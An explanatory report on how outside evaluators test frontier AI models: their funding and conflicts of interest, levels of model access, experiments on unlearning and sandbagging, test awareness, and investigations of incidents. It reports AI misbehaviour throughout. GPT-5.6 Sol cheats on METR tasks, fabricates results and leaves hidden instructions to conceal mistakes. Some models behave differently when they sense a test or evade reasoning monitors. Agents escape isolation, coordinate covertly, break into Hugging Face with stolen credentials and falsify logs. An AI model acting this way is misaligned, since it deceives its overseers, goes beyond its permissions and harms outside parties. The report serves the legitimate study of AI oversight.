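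Other organisations mix grants with commercial work. Epoch AI received $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and also lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes and commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and any data access that comes with it. The disclosure commitment matters because Epoch AI once failed to make such a disclosure in time.

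### FrontierMath and late disclosure

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. It left the problems unpublished to keep developers from training models on the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved 25.2% of the problems, against a previous best of 2.0%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, which appeared the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support.

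OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, but few outsiders knew this until the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that, according to the post, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not learned of OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. Many had assumed that only Epoch AI would see and use their work.

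Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing the source of the money, or OpenAI's access to much of the data, until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Fortune (2025) also reported his apology. Epoch AI had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the project, and it hadn't told them which one.

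Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but only verbally.

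None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch AI was still preparing those problems when the dispute began. Some commenters on the post worried that, even without training on the problems, OpenAI could run the benchmark on many experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score.

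A developer wants a high score on FrontierMath, which measures mathematical skill, but would usually prefer a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. Advance access to the questions could also help it get a low score, for instance by letting it train the model to refuse those particular questions. The disclosure came too late for anyone who had already assumed that o3's score came from a test closed to every developer, and for mathematicians who might have declined to take part.

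### Changing who pays and who chooses

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund. The leading AI companies would each pay in a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, which at 2025 levels came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

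Who chooses the evaluator matters more than whether companies pool their payments. If companies paid into a common fund but still picked their own evaluators, they could go on favouring lenient ones, as Duflo and colleagues warned about the Gujarat plants. Because the money would still come from the industry, a fund that relied on voluntary contributions might hesitate to keep hiring an assessor that several contributors disliked. Contributions would therefore have to be hard to withdraw. The fund also couldn't make a company open its models to its assessor.

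Public money would remove the dependence on industry contributions. UK AISI and CAISI are already publicly funded, but they test under voluntary agreements, so they need the developer's cooperation much as METR does. A government may also want its own country's AI companies to succeed, or may cut the budget of an evaluator whose findings are inconvenient.

Having a third party assign the evaluator directly addresses the selection problem described at the start of this section, but it is difficult in a small field. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified for the same job, whereas AI evaluators specialise, and only a few could run SecureBio's biology tests. Drawing at random from two or three qualified organisations would still be better than letting the developer choose, as long as the developer had to give a reason for rejecting the one drawn. If evaluators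 rotate, each new one has to learn the developer's systems and may miss things its predecessor would have caught.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that Euro NCAP has published independent crash-test ratings for cars since 1997 and that manufacturers take part voluntarily. Euro NCAP uses the same tests for every manufacturer, which makes it harder to avoid a poor result by choosing a more lenient tester. This approach is harder to apply to AI models before release, because testers can buy a car that is already on sale but not an unreleased model.

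Disclosing conflicts of interest is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to start now, and METR and SecureBio already do it. Readers then know when to be careful, but not how much to discount a result. Medicine hasn't solved that problem after decades of research, and in 2017 it still had no standard tool that counted industry sponsorship as a source of bias. Disclosure is most useful before the result is known, because the evaluator then can't base the decision to disclose on whether the result makes the conflict look embarrassing.

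### The case for paying evaluators

Developers and some evaluators reply that the field can't grow on donations. Good tests need scarce experts who could earn a lot elsewhere. When Anthropic offered in 2024 to pay outsiders to build new tests, it said that demand for high-quality evaluations was "outpacing the supply" (Tarantola, *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*). Koivula and Tlaie also consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field, though they wrote before METR's large fundraising round. A rule against all payment would leave testing to organisations with generous donors, and those donors would decide which risks get attention.

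Companies in many other industries, including finance and food safety, pay their own auditors, but this is weak evidence that the practice works well. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Financial auditors also work under restrictions that mostly don't apply to AI evaluators. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a body that inspects and fines the auditors of public companies, and limited the other services those auditors could sell to their clients.

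The Gujarat trial supports part of the developers' reply. Auditors in the reformed system earned nearly twice the going rate, because the old rate was too low to pay for honest measurements. An evaluator that can't afford enough staff or computing will miss dangers, even if it is independent. But the plants in the trial didn't choose the better-paid auditors or set their pay.

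## What version of the model evaluators can test, and how deeply

Even an evaluator with secure funding and no ties to the developer can test only the version of the model the developer provides. Developers can offer anything from the product customers use to the complete model, and each increase in access lets evaluators answer a question they otherwise couldn't.

### From the public product to the full weights

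Evaluators who can test only the public product can find out what an ordinary customer could get from the model. They learn much less about what it could do without its safeguards, and limits on the number of requests can keep their samples too small, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Because the model has already been released, the public is exposed to any danger before evaluators find it.

Developers can give evaluators early access to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets the evaluators' software send prompts and receive answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. Evaluators can then test whether the model is dangerous before the public has it, but the early version may not match the one released. The outside testers of GPT-4 had a weaker version than the public later got, and testing a weaker version can lead evaluators to miss a danger.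 According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model, which can lead evaluators to overstate the danger.

Evaluators with access to the final checkpoint can test the same model that will be released. Earlier checkpoints are still useful for comparison. If an ability appears in an earlier checkpoint but not in the final one, later training may have hidden it rather than removed it.

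Testing the helpful-only version shows what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, so evaluators don't mistake a refusal for inability, as they could have in SecureBio's DNA-screening task. Evaluators can still underestimate the model. UK AISI spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute tested OpenAI's models without the cyberattack guardrails in the public versions, and stressed that the results showed only the models' minimum abilities.

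The raw chain of thought helps evaluators see why a model succeeded or failed. A model may fail because it misread the instructions or held back, and a score alone would make either look like a lack of skill. But the written reasoning can leave things out. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

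Evaluators who can see a model's output probabilities can tell how likely an answer is, even if it never appears in their sample. A language model writes by giving each possible next word or word fragment a probability and then picking one. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who estimates that rate by counting right answers over a hundred attempts would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read off the 30% directly, without that error. This works less well for models that reason at length before answering, because they can reach the same answer through many different chains of reasoning.

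Internal activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Evaluators can train a simple detector, called a probe, to recognise the pattern of activations that accompanies, for example, lying. They can then check for processes inside the model that it doesn't write down, instead of taking its written reasoning at face value.

Fine-tuning access lets evaluators train the model on their own examples of a task to test whether it has an ability that no prompt has brought out, perhaps because the developer trained the model to suppress it. Without fine-tuning, they could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

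The deepest access gives evaluators the model's full weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does. Evaluators can then change any part of the model and train it towards any goal. This helps them look for behaviour that ordinary testing would almost never trigger, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular phrase. Charnock and colleagues consider backdoors very hard to find with black-box access, even for an evaluator who has all the training data. In January 2026 they wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

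### Experiments on deeper access

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how much evaluators can miss if they use only prompts. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights anyone can download, and used eight published methods to make it "unlearn" biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one model from earlier work, for a total of 65 models.

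Che and colleagues then tried to get the knowledge back in 11 ways. Five used only prompts, including some optimised by a computer search. The other six tampered with the model itself, two by altering its activations and four by altering its weights. They scored each model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Random guessing would get about 25% right, and the original model got 70%.

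| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score after the best prompt attack | Score after the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that the model treated with representation rerouting knew almost nothing about the subject. The researchers recovered nearly all of that model's original score by tampering with it. Treatment with tamper attack resistance held up much better, but it left the model barely able to write fluently, so no developer would want to release it.

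The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI also supplied private prompt attacks that most of the research team couldn't see, and fine-tuning did at least as well as those on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning was also quick, with every attack using at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. Each step slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the example texts more likely. A single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

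Some of the attacks used biology papers, so fine-tuning could have taught the models something new instead of revealing what they already knew. But it is hard to see how a model could learn that much biology from a single step on 64 examples. The more serious limit is that all 65 models came from one small model, and a much larger one might behave differently.

Evaluators who can't fine-tune a model can still learn something from tampering experiments on similar models. Che and colleagues tried to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would work on a model. Adding tampering results to the results of other prompt attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain is modest, but it suggests that tampering tests can help evaluators anticipate prompt attacks nobody has invented yet.

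A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They study it mainly with "password-locked" models, which they train to answer correctly if the prompt contains a password and badly if it doesn't. Because the researchers know the password, they can measure how much of the hidden ability a method recovers without it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers as the most widely adopted way to recover the hidden ability.

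Newer methods work directly on a model's internal activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that one of them matched fine-tuning across eleven password-locked models. On locked models released by another research team, the method recovered 99% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores for one version of the Mistral model, but only 44% for a Gemma model. Random changes to the internal activity recovered about 0%, so noise alone does not explain the method's results.

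These successes may overstate how well the methods work. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags because of goals it developed itself. In that experiment, a team had to identify which of ten models were sandbagging, but several promising methods that examine a model's internals were tried only after the sandbagging models were known. Fine-tuning also needs correct answers to train on. An evaluator can supply those for a biology quiz, but not for a dangerous task that no human knows how to do.

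### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues group the options into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that developers and evaluators can describe an arrangement in the same terms. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What else they learn | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model before release, including several checkpoints and a helpful-only version; read the raw chain of thought; turn safety classifiers on or off | Basic facts about the training data, safeguards and internal tests | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
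| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune on their own data; see output probabilities and classifier responses; control how the model picks its words | How the developer ran its internal tests | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | See and change activations; use their own training objectives; examine the classifiers directly | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | A very large jump in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

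All three levels assume at least 20 business days of testing. Under this scheme, an evaluator who gets only the launch version through an early API doesn't even reach AL1.

Giving evaluators more access increases the risk of theft. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. With the model's activations and its gradients, which show how to adjust each weight during training, an attacker might reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. Evaluators who work for several developers could also unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to another.

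The other risk is misuse. A malicious evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack, or an honest evaluator could lose its notes on how to get around a safeguard. AL1 already includes the helpful-only version, so a developer that has accepted AL1 has already accepted the risk of one of the more obvious kinds of misuse.

Many of the proposed protections are ordinary security measures: accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each person needs, logs of who opened which file, background checks and confidentiality agreements. Developers can also keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators run approved operations through an API or work on site. More experimental tools would let evaluators run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but these tools still need to become more efficient for very large models. These protections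 take staff time, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation.

They conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading developers. Past practice supports this, since companies have already offered fine-tuning and output probabilities in some form, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI scores from their safety classifiers. The experiments above also support AL2 because it includes fine-tuning, which recovered most of the suppressed knowledge in Che and colleagues' models and did as well as the newer white-box method on password-locked ones. The case for AL3 depends more on dangers that fine-tuning is poorly suited to finding, such as backdoors and models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

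### Models that recognise tests

Fine-tuning can help show what a model can do, but evaluators also want to know how it will behave when they aren't watching. Increasing evaluation awareness makes this harder to find out. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which AI agents examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

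Anthropic looks for this awareness in its models' internals as well as their written output. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

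As cheema complains, Anthropic's system card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The results make Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is if it behaved better in those transcripts because it suspected a test, and more dangerous than it is if it behaved worse. A reader who knows only the 43% figure can't tell in which direction to adjust the results.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut far less often when told that its task was a benchmark, the kind of effect that makes a model look safer than it is. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1,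 whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite effect when they compared how six models behaved in a test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use.

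This is probably because the models often guessed wrong about what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.

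The test was still somewhat useful for ranking models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A behavioural test can therefore help show which of two models behaves better, even when it gives a poor estimate of how often either will misbehave.

Deeper access helps with part of this problem. Evaluators can see in the raw chain of thought when a model writes that it suspects a test, and they may be able to detect unwritten suspicion from its activations. They can also try to suppress the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes. But to find out how the model behaves in real use, they need records of real use, which they can't get from any version of the model.

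### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had good access but still could not measure what it set out to measure. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and a helpful-only version, along with the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting the model up in Codex. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and shared some of its own test scores and reports of internal incidents. It kept the right to review METR's report before publication. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, this was still black-box access, but with most of the extras AL1 calls for.

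METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. This is a measure of difficulty and has nothing to do with how long the AI works, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR mostly gets the human times by paying skilled professionals to do the tasks, which cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve, which can be written as:

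P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

To place that point accurately, METR needs long tasks that the model fails as well as shorter ones that it completes. It was already running out of the long ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the estimate of about 12 hours for that model had a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

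GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made the problem worse. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol found information about the hidden answers or checks instead of solving the task. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same test setup. OpenAI had seen similar behaviour. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) quotes the model's system card, in which OpenAI admits cases of cheating and fabricated research results.

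METR had to decide how to score these runs, and an example with invented numbers shows why the decision matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%, and the time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the evaluator excludes the four cheating runs, the rate is 3 out of 6, or 50%, and the horizon is 16 hours.

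The same choice produced METR's three estimates:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the reliable range |

Each rule depends on a doubtful assumption about what would have happened without cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the evaluator assumes the model couldn't have solved any of those tasks honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. If it counts as success, the evaluator credits the model with skills it never showed. Leaving the runs out avoids bias only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, 71 hours is too high. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of its most informative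 long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

Careful checking exposed the cheating. METR normally uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. With Sol, the reviewers also had the raw chain of thought, in which METR saw the model reasoning about the test environment. A grader that looked only at the finished work would have accepted many of the cheated answers, and METR might have reported a time horizon of hundreds of hours.

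But an evaluator who knows that a run is invalid still doesn't know what a valid one would have shown. METR could have changed the instructions and tried again, since it thinks the wording of a task affects how often models cheat. Even with no cheating, it would have had only five very long tasks, and access to the weights wouldn't have given it more.

METR has since added tasks that would take humans far longer, and more open-ended ones that call for judgement, in a November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are harder to solve by finding a hidden answer, but people have to grade them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,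 2026) still describes the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

METR found Sol's cheating reassuring in one respect. The model misbehaved so openly that both OpenAI and METR noticed, which suggested to METR that they would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to hide their faults.

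Later models show fewer faults in some tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan reported that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its tests in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. These tests differ from METR's, so the figures can't be compared directly with Sol's. The models may have become more honest, but peralice's result for Fable 5.2 is a reason to check whether they recognised that they were being tested. METR doubts that a traditional pre-release evaluation could settle the question, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

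## Access to the company's records, systems and staff

Developers also make safety claims that evaluators can't check by testing the finished model, even with access to its full weights. A developer might claim that its training never rewarded deception, that its staff use unreleased models under close supervision, or that nothing has gone seriously wrong. The evidence for these claims is in the company's records and in what its employees know.

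In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal hacking exercise broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An evaluator could therefore have tested every model OpenAI was about to release without encountering it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. If an evaluator had asked during that week, OpenAI could have said in good faith that it knew of no such attack.

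### Which records would test which claims

| Developer's claim | Records that would test it | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Training didn't reward deceiving or undermining people | Training data, the code that scored the model's work, notes on fixes during training | Engineers who ran the training |
| Staff use the model only within certain limits | Logs of internal use, lists of what each agent has permission to do | Staff who use it every day |
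| There have been no serious incidents | Alerts from monitoring systems, full transcripts, security tickets | Whoever was on call |
| Safeguards cover every use | A list of everywhere the model runs, compared with a list of where the safeguards are on | Engineers who grant exceptions |
| The company keeps its safety commitments | Dated approvals, internal objections and the replies to them | People who made the decisions, and people who disagreed |

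Training records can show where a behaviour came from. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that, during training, OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users. Evaluators with only the final model might catch it hiding a mistake, but they wouldn't learn about those instructions.

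To check whether safeguards cover every use, evaluators need to know where the developer has switched them on. Suppose a monitoring system catches 99% of harmful actions wherever it runs, but the company runs it on only 80% of internal use. An evaluator who tested only the monitoring system would report 99%, even though it catches about 79% of harmful actions overall, if they are equally common in monitored and unmonitored use.

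Claims about internal use can depend on evidence that no outsider could recreate, and an evaluator who gets access to that evidence may find it weak. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating research, based on a staff survey, internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. In its original review, METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

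Some kinds of inside evidence are also easier for a developer to shape than others. For its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Staff wrote the documents for their own purposes, so they had less reason to make them reassuring. The company can polish a written answer before sending it. In an interview, the evaluator can ask follow-up questions, but the employee may misremember or be afraid to speak. Raw logs avoid most of these problems, though someone still has to decide which logs to share.

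### The Hugging Face investigation

After the break-in, OpenAI let three outsiders examine some of its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, was under contract to METR for the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods and findings.

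OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in the system that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. The research prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

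On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the models reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

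The return visits made a large difference. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, they got 1,196 transcripts, including some they had already seen, chosen by the simpler rule that each had to mention the location of the main message board. They then learned that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, usually one that was giving assignments to many others, and not a stage of the agents' project as they had thought. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the published account would probably have got this wrong.

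Wijk and colleagues also checked how complete the new data were by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps.

The investigators couldn't run the prototype, so they couldn't test whether different instructions changed its behavior. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for datasets. OpenAI supplied additional ones several times.

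OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. For example, the investigators thought GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity classifiers, which OpenAI had switched off for the exercise, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they had no mandate to check this.

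#### Using AI agents to read the records

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

The agents' work was often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

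Wijk and colleagues tried to check the analysis agents' work by hand but had to take much of it on trust. They found no case of an agent lying to them, though they weren't confident they would have noticed. They believed a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

The agents under investigation may have altered the records too. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the log show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. Human employees can also falsify records, but auditors rarely have to consider whether the system they are auditing has edited its own logs.

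#### OpenAI's changes to the report

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private version had contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some numbers and some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. In response to other feedback from OpenAI, the investigators made corrections and revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

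They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. They also admitted that their drafting and redaction decisions had been affected by a worry that a harsh process would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stood by their substantive claims.

Readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been more critical. The factual findings are probably more reliable than the tone, because they rest on thousands of messages and transcripts, and it would be strange to publish so many embarrassing details while softening the central facts.

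OpenAI published its own account on the same day. According to Fortune (2026), it ran to 37 pages and covered what happened before and after the attack, while the outside report ran to 91 pages on a much shorter period. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account before publication or checked its claims. The public therefore has outside evidence about the events of 7 to 13 July, but relies mostly on OpenAI's account for how the behaviour developed and whether the company has fixed the cause.

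### Anthropic's three tiers

Embedded evaluators could, in principle, avoid some of these problems because they are present before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to employees, so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see.

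In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems.

Anthropic gives external evaluators three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations, and those in the middle tier get more information. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also at an early stage.

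Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, by default, the models' architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture, but says it will generally try to share it after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture could matter for safety, because a model's architecture affects how much reasoning it can do without writing anything down, and therefore how far anyone can rely on its chain of thought.

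The METR team also works separately from METR's other staff. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it prevents the six team members from asking most of their colleagues for help with a puzzling result.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give each a specific job.

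Apollo has the most detailed brief. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for covertly working against their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo will get training data, records of changes OpenAI made during training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring systems have flagged. These are close to the records needed to assess such claims, although The Geek reports that Apollo will see only part of the source code.

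METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitoring missed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, which thezvi quotes, that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. If METR found no misbehaviour in this run, that would show little about other runs, including any that produced a model like the Hugging Face prototype.

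| Arrangement | Team and duration | Scope | Limits on material | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with office space at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | No customer data or legally privileged information; architecture case by case | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | One review under way; more access possible afterwards | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrower access than METR's | Narrower access than METR's |
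| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months | Four claims about models covertly working against developers | Part of the source code; OpenAI can limit access for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| OpenAI and METR | Two assessments, the second subject to agreement on its scope | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's description doesn't mention interviews |
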